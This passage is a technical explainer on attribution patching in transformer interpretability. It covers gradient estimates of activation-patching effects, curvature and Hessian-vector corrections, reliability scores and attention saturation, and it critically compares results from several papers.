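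The same formula works for anything in the model whose value a researcher could replace. An edge patch changes what one later component reads from one earlier component, while all other components keep reading the base value. Nanda suggests imagining a separate copy of the residual stream that only the later component reads. Let g be the gradient with respect to this copy, which includes only the influence that passes through the later component. If u is the earlier component's output, then

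Δ ≈ g·(u_source − u_base).

An attention head reads the residual stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so each earlier component has three edges into it. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 28,512 edges between them, and exact patching would need a run for each edge. The gradient method still needs only three passes, followed by a matrix multiplication that combines every earlier component's change with every later component's gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, call this edge attribution patching and use the highest-scoring edges to propose circuits.

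Edge scores can show how a head produces its effect as well as how large the effect is. In Nanda's IOI results, S-inhibition head 8.6 had strong incoming edges from two induction heads and duplicate-token head 3.0, all through its values. Its outgoing edges mainly reached the name movers through their queries. These connections agree with the roles that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand.

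For a single attention weight A, the formula is

Δ ≈ (∂M/∂A)·(A_source − A_base).

Applying the estimate to attention weights separates the effect of where a head attends from the effect of the information it moves. A 1,024-token prompt has 524,800 of these weights per head, one for each pair of positions. The first step after the patch is exactly linear, because an attention weight multiplies a value vector. However, if only one weight changes, the head's weights no longer add up to one. Researchers can avoid this by patching the score before the softmax, but then the estimate also has to approximate the softmax.

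For zero ablation, δ = −a and

Δ ≈ −∇M(a)·a.

The score is therefore minus the activation times the gradient, though many authors drop the minus sign so that a positive score means a helpful component. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, with no source prompt.

Nanda applies this version to attention weights to see which connections matter on any piece of text. Many heads pay a lot of attention to irrelevant tokens, but these connections get low scores because their gradients are small. However, this version doesn't control for the rest of the task. On IOI sentences, the scores may also pick up connections that help the model predict that a name should come next. Comparing two matched prompts would cancel out the effects of these connections.

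### Which scores add up

The scores of all heads in one layer add up to the score of that layer's attention block. Each head adds its output to the residual stream at the same point, so the metric has the same gradient g with respect to every head's output at a given position. If δₕ is the change in head h, then

Σ g·δₕ = g·Σ δₕ,

and Σ δₕ is the change in the whole block's output. For the same reason, the scores of an MLP's neurons add up to the MLP's score, and a head's scores at separate positions add up to its score for the whole prompt. This is convenient because a researcher can calculate the finest scores once and then group them in different ways. But it is a property of the linear approximation, and exact effects generally do not add up like this. Two heads in a layer that form an OR gate each have an NIE of zero, but noising both breaks the behaviour.

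Scores from different layers do not sum to the total effect, even when every estimate is exact. Suppose an early component has activation a, a later one computes b = 2a, and the metric is m = a + b. On the corrupted prompt a is 0, and on the clean prompt it is 1, so the total effect is 3. Patching a alone also changes b, so its effect is 3. Patching b alone has an effect of 2. The scores sum to 5 because both include a's effect through b.

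Edge scores separate the two routes. The direct edge from a to the output scores 1 and the edge from a to b scores 2, which add up to a's score. Summing component scores across a deep model counts each route once for every component on it, so it makes little sense to express a component's score as a percentage of that sum.

### From pruning to patching

The zero-ablation version is the oldest, and it came from attempts to make image networks faster. In *PerforatedCNNs*, Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015) skipped some calculations in a network's layers and filled the gaps with nearby values. To decide where this would do least harm, they estimated how much the training loss would change if each output were set to zero. Their formula was the absolute value of activation times gradient, summed over the channels at each image position and averaged over the training data. The complete method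 made two standard networks two to four times faster with a small loss of accuracy.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) independently derived a similar formula in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They used it to choose which feature maps, the grids of activations that each image filter produces, to remove. One of their networks, VGG-16, has 4,224 feature maps, and testing each by removing it was too slow to repeat after every pruning step. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990, ignored the gradient on the grounds that it is close to zero once training has finished, and instead used second derivatives. In Molchanov and colleagues' implementation, calculating them took 30 times as long as calculating the gradient score.

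Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the score to transformers. They multiplied each attention head's output by a mask variable equal to 1 and took the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask. By the chain rule, this gradient equals the head's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. They removed the lowest-scoring heads first and could cut 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in a BERT text classifier without a noticeable loss of performance.

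Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in the order given by an exact test, which disabled each head separately and measured the change in performance. The gradient order worked better. Pruning results are therefore weak evidence that the gradient score accurately predicts the effect of removing one head. If the score succeeded because of that accuracy, the exact test should have done at least as well. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the exact test used translation quality or accuracy and the gradient score used the loss.

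Interpretability researchers had begun to adopt the score by 2022, when *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* used it to extract circuits from image networks. Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March of that year, together with Chris Olah and others. The main change was to replace the step to zero with the difference in activations between two matched prompts, and the training loss with a metric for one behaviour. This turned a score for deciding what to delete into an estimate of a particular causal effect. Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to find candidates for more rigorous tests, not as a replacement for those tests.

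The older version is still in use. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) prunes heads using Michel and colleagues' score combined with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention. It adds this measure because heads with very different attention patterns can get similar gradient scores.

### Averaging over prompts

Because effects vary between prompt pairs, researchers usually average the scores over many pairs. They must multiply the gradient by δ within each pair before averaging. Suppose the gradient and δ are both +1 on one pair and both −1 on another. The estimated effect is +1 on each pair, but the average gradient and average δ are both zero, so multiplying the averages would give zero.

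Averaging the signed scores estimates the average effect, which can be small even if the component matters on every prompt. For example, head 8.6's PIE varies widely between pairs. Its mean is −0.02, but if its effects are normally distributed, their average absolute size is about 0.24. Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take absolute values before averaging, because otherwise large positive and negative contributions cancelled out.

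Molchanov and colleagues had another reason to take absolute values. Training pushes the average gradient of the loss towards zero, so the signed score averages almost zero for both important and unimportant feature maps. The average absolute score still reflects how much the signed scores vary. For a normal distribution centred on zero, it equals √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. This reason does not directly apply to most patching experiments, since training does not minimise the logit difference between two chosen names.

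Taking absolute values first also changes the quantity being estimated. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but their estimate averages the absolute values. Even with perfect gradients, this estimate could never be lower than the true importance and would often be higher. They accept this because it makes an important component less likely to get a low score when positive and negative values from different prompts cancel. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they would discover an inflated score through their exact patches.

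Averaging absolute values is harder to defend when the scores are the final result. It makes a head that harms the answer look the same as one that helps. It also prevents random errors from cancelling, so a component with no effect still gets a positive score if its estimates are noisy. The simplest solution is to store the signed score for every pair and report both the signed and absolute averages, which requires no further runs.

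Neither average removes an error that recurs from prompt to prompt. When Zhang and colleagues compared gradient estimates with exact patches in GPT-2, each component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another, and the errors were consistently biased away from zero. Four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Averaging over more prompts would make the estimates for those components more precise but would not remove the bias.

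## Curvature and the size of the error

The errors that remain after averaging come mostly from curvature. The slope changes as the activation moves from its old value to its new one, but the estimate uses only the slope at the start.

### The quadratic term and the remainder

Suppose the activation moves from a to a + δ in a straight line, and let m(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric after a fraction t of the journey. The exact effect Δ is m(1) − m(0), and the gradient estimate is the starting slope m′(0). The second derivative m″(t) measures how fast the slope changes, and it equals δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of M at that point of the path. If the curvature is constant, the slope changes by δᵀHδ over the whole path. Its average is then half of that away from its starting value, so the error is exactly ½δᵀHδ. In general,

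Δ − ∇M(a)·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ),

with H taken at the starting point a. The remainder Φ(δ) appears when the curvature itself changes along the path.

In the earlier example, where m = a²/2, the curvature is 1 everywhere. For the patch from 6 to 15, the gradient estimate is 54 and the quadratic term is ½·9² = 40.5. Together they give 94.5, the exact effect.

Zhang and Wang bound the remainder using a smoothness assumption. The metric must be twice continuously differentiable near the path, and there must be a finite constant L₃ such that

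‖H(a + tδ) − H(a)‖ ≤ L₃ t‖δ‖ for all t between 0 and 1.

The norm on the left is the most that the difference between the two matrices can stretch a vector of length 1. Under this assumption, |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6. Halving a patch therefore halves the estimate, divides the quadratic term by four and divides the bound on the remainder by eight. For small enough patches, the quadratic term makes up nearly all of the error, and the error relative to the estimate shrinks in proportion to the patch's size.

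GELU and SiLU, smooth activation functions used in many transformers, satisfy the assumption, as does softmax. Layer normalization also satisfies it, except where the entries of the vector being normalized have almost no variance. ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), violates it because its slope jumps at zero.

Nobody can calculate L₃ exactly for a real model, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from the Hessian at three points on each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound always holds with the true L₃, so the exceptions suggest that the three points missed the sharpest changes in curvature. In GPT-2 small, the exceptions were concentrated in the first layer.

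### A saturating example

The function log σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), shows how the quadratic term can improve or worsen an estimate. If a model chooses between only two answers and x is the logit difference, log σ(x) is the log probability of the correct answer. At x = 0, both answers are equally likely, the slope is ½ and the second derivative is −¼. For a step of length s from x = 0, the first-order estimate of the change is s/2 and the second-order estimate is s/2 − s²/8.

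| Step | True change | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 2.000 | 0.000 |

The correction removes nearly all of the error for a step of 1 but overshoots for a step of 4. The log probability can never rise by more than 0.693 from this starting point, but the correction grows with the square of the step, and at a step of 4 it reduces the estimate from 2.0 to zero. Zero is still closer to the truth than 2.0 is, but a component with that estimate would drop out of any ranking. Beyond a step of about 6.2, the corrected estimate is worse than the uncorrected one.

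Adding more terms of the Taylor series doesn't solve the problem. This series converges only for steps shorter than π, so at a step of 4 the estimates swing more widely as terms are added. The estimate is 1.33 with terms up to the fourth order, −0.09 with terms up to the sixth and 1.64 with terms up to the eighth.

If the metric were the logit difference itself, both first-order estimates would be exact. But curvature can also arise inside the model, and changing the metric doesn't remove that curvature. Syed and colleagues moved an edge's activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one and found a concave curve like this one, so the slope at the clean end overestimated the effect.

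### Computing the correction

The Hessian for a 768-entry activation has 589,824 entries, but the quadratic term needs only its product with δ. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives this without ever constructing the matrix:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient g = ∇M(a), and keep the record of operations that produced it.
2. Compute the single number g·δ with δ held fixed, and differentiate it with respect to a. The result is Hδ.
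3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the gradient estimate.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps, calculate a new gradient and quadratic term at the start of each step, and add up the results. Each step has a remainder of at most L₃(‖δ‖/K)³/6, so the total error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). Doubling the number of steps therefore divides the bound by four. For log σ with δ = 4, the estimate is 0 with one step, 0.528 with two and 0.637 with four, compared with a true change of 0.675. Going from two steps to four reduces the error from 0.147 to 0.038, a factor of nearly four.

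Correcting the estimates for curvature is difficult to do for many components at once. Let F(t₁, …, t_N) be the metric when each component i shifts by tᵢδᵢ. One backward pass gives all N first derivatives, but correcting the estimate for patching component i alone requires ∂²F/∂tᵢ². A single Hessian-vector product (HVP) in which all components move together instead gives, for each component i, the sum of ∂²F/∂tᵢ∂tⱼ over every component j. This sum includes interactions with components that patching i alone leaves unchanged.

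For the AND gate, Y = MB, the gradient estimates for M and B in the corrupted run are both correctly zero, and so are the second derivatives with respect to each component alone. But a joint HVP gives 1 for both components because of their interaction, so the correction would wrongly change both estimates from 0 to ½.

Zhang and Wang define the correction for one component at a time, but their explanation of why it takes little computation describes extracting every component's correction from a joint product. These two quantities can differ greatly. For Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio of the root sum of squares of each attention head's interaction terms to the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77 for all 1,152.

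Separate Hessian-vector products (HVPs) avoid this problem but are slow. An exact patch takes one forward pass, whereas an HVP takes a forward pass and two backward passes. Zhang and colleagues found that one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches and the HVPs one by one. In Gemma-2-9B, a five-step correction of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates took 169 seconds per layer on IOI, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds. The correction only reduced the layer's total error from 1.47% to 1.31% of the total effect, since it did not change the other neurons' estimates.

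For an individual component, measuring the effect usually makes more sense than correcting the estimate. A joint product takes little enough compute to use on a whole model, but it does not estimate the correction specified by the theory.

### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to predict which estimates are unreliable. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a)·δ|),

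the size of the quadratic term relative to the gradient estimate. Despite its name, a high score means that the estimate is less reliable. In the log σ example, R is 0.25 for a step of 1 and 1 for a step of 4. The actual errors are 0.24 and 0.66 times the estimates, so the score is a good guide for the short step and too pessimistic for the long one.

The remainder determines how far the score can be off. If α = L₃‖δ‖³/(3|δᵀHδ|) is below 1, the actual error divided by the estimate lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R. The score is undefined when the gradient estimate is zero and very large when the estimate is close to zero.

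Zhang and Wang propose correcting only components whose score exceeds a threshold, and report getting 97% of the benefit for 28% of the compute on IOI in GPT-2 small. But the score already requires the Hessian-vector product (HVP), and the one-step correction then takes a single addition. The 28% therefore cannot include a separate HVP for every component's score. The threshold saves time only if the score comes from a joint product that takes little compute, or if the next step takes more compute, as a multi-step correction does.

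The score's ability to find bad estimates is also less clear than the headline results suggest. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate would score higher than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

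These figures are hard to reconcile. If the score separated flagged from unflagged estimates at those rates but ordered the estimates within each group at random, its AUC would be 0.79. An AUC of 0.70 means that the ordering within the groups was worse than random, unless the figures come from different samples.

Elsewhere the paper reports an AUC above 0.97 in every model tested, after dividing components into quartiles by the size of the patch or of the true effect and excluding the lowest quartile. This and the 0.70 result can both be correct if most bad estimates are in that quartile, which is plausible because a small absolute error is a large relative one when the true effect is near zero. Missing these estimates does little harm. However, a researcher can't sort components by true effect without first patching them, so 0.70 is the better guide to how the score performs on an unsorted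 list.

The score did help with head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues had classed it as a previous-token head.) The head had the seventh-largest exact effect on IOI, 0.765, but its gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Its score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The quadratic correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, making up less than half of what the gradient had missed.

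### How much the correction gained

The main experiments covered attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks: IOI, greater-than and factual recall. For IOI, Zhang and Wang swapped the names. For the other two tasks, they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one. The metric was the log probability of the correct next token.

To measure accuracy, they took the five heads with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of their estimates, and divided by the range of exact effects. These are the results, in percent:

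| Task | Model | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Greater-than | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
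| Greater-than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | not reported |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Factual recall | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Factual recall | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Factual recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step correction removed most of the error on IOI in four of the five models, but much less on factual recall. In Pythia-410M on IOI, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for the Taylor approximation, as with the step of 4 in log σ. Several shorter steps brought the error below its original level.

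In the table, the one-step correction reduced this top-five error for attention heads by 92% for Gemma-2-2B on greater-than and by between 4% and 62% in twelve other cases, but increased it in the remaining case. These results do not support the 72–90% reduction stated in the paper's text. That figure matches a different analysis in the appendix, which takes medians over all heads and prompts. The typical head in that analysis had an error of only 4–7% before the correction and about 1% after it. The correction therefore worked better on heads whose estimates were already good than on the heads that matter most.

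The errors left after five steps are also hard to explain by curvature. With enough steps, the multi-step correction should converge on the exact effect, and so should integrated gradients, which averages gradients along the path, when applied to one head at a time. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, five correction steps left an error of 40.7% and averaging ten gradients left 40.6%. For IOI in Pythia-410M, averaging 35 gradients left a slightly larger error than averaging ten (18.5% compared with 17.3%). If curvature between the sampled points caused the error, adding points should have reduced it.

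The two methods level off at the same error, which suggests a cause other than complicated curvature, such as numerical precision or a mismatch between the exact patches and the path used for the gradients. The small gains on factual recall are therefore weak evidence that the task involves unusually complicated curvature.

Better estimates improved the rankings, mostly near the top. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the share of the true top five heads that appeared in the estimated top five rose from 70% to 83% with five steps. The one-step correction barely changed the order of heads overall. Zhang and Wang also used the scores to choose edges for circuits in six combinations of model and task. By one of their two measures, circuits chosen with the five-step correction preserved more of the model's behaviour than those chosen with plain gradients in all six combinations. By the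 other measure, they did so in five.

### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that the main source of error is the network's response downstream of the patch, not the nonlinearity at the patched component. When they patched neurons just before the activation function, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times the activation function's, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%.

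This comparison leaves out a necessary factor. Let z be the neuron's input, y = f(z) its output and M the metric. The chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/dy)·f″(z) + (d²M/dy²)·f′(z)².

Local curvature contributes f″(z) multiplied by dM/dy, the effect of the neuron's output on the metric. Zhang and Wang compared the left-hand side with f″(z) alone. If everything after the neuron were linear, so that M = c·y, all of the curvature would be local, but the ratio they measured would be c, which varies from neuron to neuron. Neurons with c between 2 and 66 would produce the reported range. If c varied much more than f″(z), the correlation could also be close to zero. The omission of dM/dy probably also explains why the local correction did so badly.

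The paper's results include a more direct test. Replacing a neuron's input z with z′ has exactly the same effect as replacing its output f(z) with f(z′). The two patches differ only in whether the gradient estimate has to approximate the activation function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches before the activation function and 4.3% for patches after it; in Pythia-2.8B, it was 35.4% and 6.2%. The downstream network is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the gap.

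Results from the last layer of Pythia-410M are consistent with this. Only linear operations and the final layer normalization separate the neurons in that layer from the logits, but estimates for patches before the activation function still had an error of 33% with a raw logit as the metric, 39% with the logit difference and 41% with log probability. Most of the error for these neurons must therefore come from the activation function. A researcher can avoid that part of the error without extra computation by estimating the effect of the neuron's output instead of its input.

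Downstream curvature explains the errors for attention heads, but this is because Zhang and Wang patched each head's output. That output comes after the head's softmax, so the gradient estimate had no local nonlinearity to approximate. For queries and keys, the softmax is the next nonlinear step, so the estimate has to approximate it too.

One part of AtP\*, the corrected method of Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the softmax exactly for patches to queries and keys. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their main comparison, citing differences in granularity. Their appendix tests a reimplementation on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, where it reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the one-step HVP correction reduced it to 1.0%. But the appendix lists the reimplementation as needing one backward pass, whereas the full AtP\* needs an extra backward pass for every layer. The comparison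 is also limited to head outputs, and Kramár and colleagues designed the softmax correction for queries and keys.

### When the estimate is accurate

The size of the patch relative to the residual stream makes a large difference. Because of layer normalization, a patch that replaces much of the stream also changes how later layers read the rest. Large patches are also more likely to push neurons and attention weights into regions where their slopes are different. These are the median relative errors that Zhang and Wang found, in percent:

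| Patched component | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Neuron, after activation function | not reported | 4.3 | not reported |
| Neuron, before activation function | 32.8 | 35.2 | not reported |
| Whole MLP output | not reported | not reported | 45.6 |
| Whole residual stream | 42.1 | 45.4 | not reported |

Nanda had seen much the same pattern in the original comparison on GPT-2 small. Attribution patching matched exact patching closely for attention heads, including their queries, keys and values, and for the outputs of most layers, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP. Nanda suspected that layer normalization was largely responsible for the errors in the residual stream.

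A later experiment makes that explanation less likely. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 small with a version fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. Estimates for the residual stream were no more accurate in the modified model, with an average improvement across layers of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). Fine-tuning could have changed other parts of the model, but the remaining nonlinearities were evidently enough to keep the errors large.

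*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) measured the Pearson correlation between gradient estimates and exact patches in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 100 IOI prompt pairs. The correlation was weakest for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large it was 0.006, so the scores as a whole were useless as a linear guide to the true effects. A few extreme values can dominate a Pearson correlation, however, so this result doesn't show that most of the individual estimates were bad.

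Dividing a component into smaller parts makes the estimate for each part more accurate. If a patch consists of n equal parts, each part has 1/n of the original estimate but only 1/n² of the quadratic error. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 learned features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small and found that uncorrected estimates had correlations above 0.999 with the results of exact patches. For individual neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found total errors of 1.4–1.8% of the total effect.

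Gradient-based estimates can be accurate for individual components but inaccurate when added up to predict the effect of patching them all together. Suppose that in the example m = a²/2, nine components each add 1 to an activation that starts at 6. Patching any one of them changes m by 6.5, and the estimate of 6 is only 8% too low. Patching all nine changes m by 94.5, but the estimates add up to 54. The exact individual effects add up to only 58.5, so most of the shortfall comes from interactions between the components.

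Having fewer nonlinear steps between the patch and the metric should also reduce the error. The clearest evidence comes from comparing patches made before and after a neuron's activation function. Depth in the network is a less reliable predictor. In GPT-2 small, the median estimate of L₃ fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, so curvature changed much less along patches near the output. Gemma-2-2B did not show this trend, and in Pythia-410M the reliability scores on IOI were worst in the middle layers.

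Closer prompt pairs usually give smaller patches and therefore better estimates. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error for heads was 7.4% when the prompts differed in one random token, 16.1% when the new activations came from a different prompt, and 18.3% when Zhang and Wang set the activations to zero. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error was 4.9% with activations from another prompt and 13.2% with zeros. On the same task in Pythia-410M, however, the error was lower with zeros (9.4%) than with activations from another prompt (13.3%).

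The approximation's accuracy can differ sharply between models even when the experimental design is the same. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by substituting synonyms, reversing directions ("left" for "right") or deleting the text, and then patched the attention output in the layers that generate the robot's movements. The metric was the squared error between the model's output and a target taken from a recorded demonstration.

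The correlation between the gradient estimates and the effects of exact patches was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.49). The estimates for π0.5 were usually too small, especially in early layers, and some also had the wrong sign when the instruction reversed a direction. In four layers, exact patches reduced the error metric by roughly 0.05 to 0.35, while the gradient predicted increases of 0.0002 to 0.0013. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

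The curvature of the squared-error metric cannot explain the wrong signs. If the model's output were a linear function of the patched activation, a patch that changed the output by u would change the metric by 2r·u + ‖u‖², where r is the output minus the target before the patch. The gradient estimate would be 2r·u, which omits only ‖u‖². That term is never negative, so the exact effect could never be lower than the estimate. In those four layers the exact effect was much lower, so the model itself must be nonlinear, which fits Wulff and Cangelosi's suggestion of a threshold or saturation effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference made attribution patching work in one and fail in the other.

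## Why the gradient misses important components

Kramár and colleagues traced the false negatives of gradient estimates to two causes, saturation and cancellation. In saturation, the base run's input to a nonlinear function falls in a flat region, where the slope gives almost no information about the effect of a patch that moves the input out of that region. In cancellation, a component has large positive and negative effects along different paths, and a small error in estimating one of them can cancel most of their sum.

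### Attention to one position is a sigmoid

Saturation is easiest to see in the softmax of an attention head. The weight on position j is exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sⱼ) + C), where C is the sum of exp(s) over all the other positions. If only sⱼ changes, C is a constant. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(sⱼ) then gives

Aⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(sⱼ − log C)) = σ(sⱼ − log C).

The attention weight is therefore a sigmoid of the score minus log C. Its slope is Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ), which peaks at ¼ when the weight is one half and is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1.

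Suppose a patch moves this relative score from −6 to 2. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.881, a change of 0.878. But the slope at −6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of 0.020, less than a fortieth of the true change. If the base run instead has the score of 2, the slope is 0.105 and the gradient predicts a change of magnitude 0.840, close to the true 0.878.

| Score moves | True change in weight | Gradient estimate |
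|---|---|---|
| From −6 to 2 | 0.878 | 0.020 |
| From 2 to −6 | −0.878 | −0.840 |
| From 0 to 8 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| From −6 to 6 | 0.995 | 0.030 |
| From −6 to −4 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

A patch that leaves a flat region gets an estimate near zero, however large its true effect. A patch that enters a flat region starts on a steeper slope, so the linear estimate may continue far beyond the point where the curve levels off, and this overestimate is a false positive. In the move from 0 to 8, for example, the estimated increase in the weight is 2, although a weight can never exceed 1.

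Switching the base run therefore helps if only one of the two runs is saturated. It doesn't help when the score moves from −6 to 6, because the slope is equally small at both ends.

When the slope is small, the effect is sometimes small too. Moving the score from −6 to −4 leaves the weight below 0.02, so a low estimate is appropriate. To raise a small weight α to one half, the score must rise by about log(1/α), which is 6 for a weight of 0.0025. Whether a patch raises the score that much depends on the prompts. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found places in the residual stream where copying the entire state from another prompt had no significant effect, but copying it only along one direction, trained to change the answer, did. Most of these larger effects came from changes in later attention weights. An artificial patch can therefore raise an attention weight that no ordinary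 patch would raise.

The quadratic correction that Zhang and Wang propose does little to improve the estimate for a saturated weight, because the second derivative is also tiny there. In the move from −6 to 2, the correction raises the estimate from 0.020 to only 0.098. Their reliability score would be about 4, however, far above their threshold of 0.3, so it can be used to detect saturation even when the correction does not fix the estimate.

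Saturation may be less common in the name movers of GPT-2 small. These heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name, and the slope at a weight of 0.58 is 0.24, close to its maximum. This could be one reason Nanda found that gradient estimates for queries and keys closely matched exact patches in that model. The average isn't strong evidence, though, because weights near 0 on some prompts and near 1 on others could also produce it.

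### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues correct the estimates for queries and keys by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. Let gₖ be the slope of the metric with respect to the attention weight on position k. For a query, the procedure is:

1. Run both prompts and store their queries and keys. Run a backward pass from the clean run and store gₖ for every attention weight.
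2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, and apply the softmax to get the patched weights A′ₖ.
3. Estimate the effect as Σ (A′ₖ − Aₖ)·gₖ, summed over all positions k.

A patched query changes all of its scores at once, so the sigmoid formula does not apply and step 2 needs the full softmax. A patched key at position j changes only one score for each query that can attend to it. For each of these queries:

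1. Compute the new score from the clean query and the corrupted key.
2. Add the change in score to log(Aⱼ / (1 − Aⱼ)), the log odds of the old weight, and apply the sigmoid to get A′ⱼ.
3. Multiply the other weights by (1 − A′ⱼ) / (1 − Aⱼ), so that all of them again add up to one.
4. Calculate Σ (A′ₖ − Aₖ)·gₖ, and add up the results for all queries.

On a prompt with T tokens, recalculating every weight for every pair of a key and a query would take an amount of work proportional to T³. The sum in step 4 has a simpler form that avoids this:

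Σ (A′ₖ − Aₖ)·gₖ = (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ)·(gⱼ − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average of gₖ over the other positions, weighted by how much attention each one gets. This requires only one number per pair, so the work grows with T². Correcting all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

The same notation shows exactly what the correction changes. If δs is the change in score, the ordinary gradient estimate for one query is

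Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ)·δs·(gⱼ − ḡ).

The correction replaces the predicted change in the weight, Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ)·δs, with the true change, A′ⱼ − Aⱼ. Suppose that moving all of a head's attention from the other positions to position j would raise the logit difference by 3 at the current slopes, so gⱼ − ḡ = 3. If the score moves from −6 to 2, the correction raises the estimate from 0.06 to 2.63.

The corrected estimate can still have errors from the computation after the softmax. Because a head's output is a linear function of its attention weights, the corrected estimate for a query equals the ordinary gradient estimate for the resulting change in the head's output. The correction therefore treats a query or key patch as a patch to the head's output, for which gradient estimates usually work well.

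Kramár and colleagues tested the saturation explanation in Pythia-12B on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, with Beijing replacing Barcelona in the corrupted prompt. Many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed some attention weight, as the explanation predicts. Recomputing the softmax removed most of these false negatives. However, the comparison used ranks, so it doesn't show how close the corrected estimates were to the true effects.

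### Saturation elsewhere in the network

The correction covers only the softmax that directly follows the patched query or key. If a head's output influences the answer through a later head's attention, and that attention is saturated, the gradient for the first head's output still misses this influence. This might partly explain why, in the same paper, the corrected method ranked components notably worse for denoising than for noising on IOI in Pythia-12B, since switching the base run changes which later heads are saturated. Kramár and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation for the result.

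Neurons can saturate too. GELU is almost flat for strongly negative inputs, so moving a neuron's input from −4 to 2 raises its output by 1.95, while the gradient at −4 gives a predicted fall of 0.003. This problem doesn't arise when researchers patch the neuron's output, but it does when they score an edge into the neuron. For these edges, Kramár and colleagues suggest estimating the change in the neuron's input and recomputing the activation function exactly before multiplying by the gradient. If each neuron is a separate component, this requires no extra multiplications.

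Correcting edges into queries and keys takes more computation, because each incoming component changes the attention scores differently and the softmax must be recomputed for each one. For short prompts of T tokens, the number of multiplications for these edges grows by a factor of about (T + 1)/2, or roughly 50 for 100 tokens. *EAP-GP* (2025), a later method for finding circuits, also aims to reduce the errors from saturation.

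### Metrics that start at their minimum

The choice of metric can cause the same failure in every component at once. KL divergence from the unpatched model is never negative and is zero in the base run, so the base run is at the metric's minimum. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so all first-order scores are zero.

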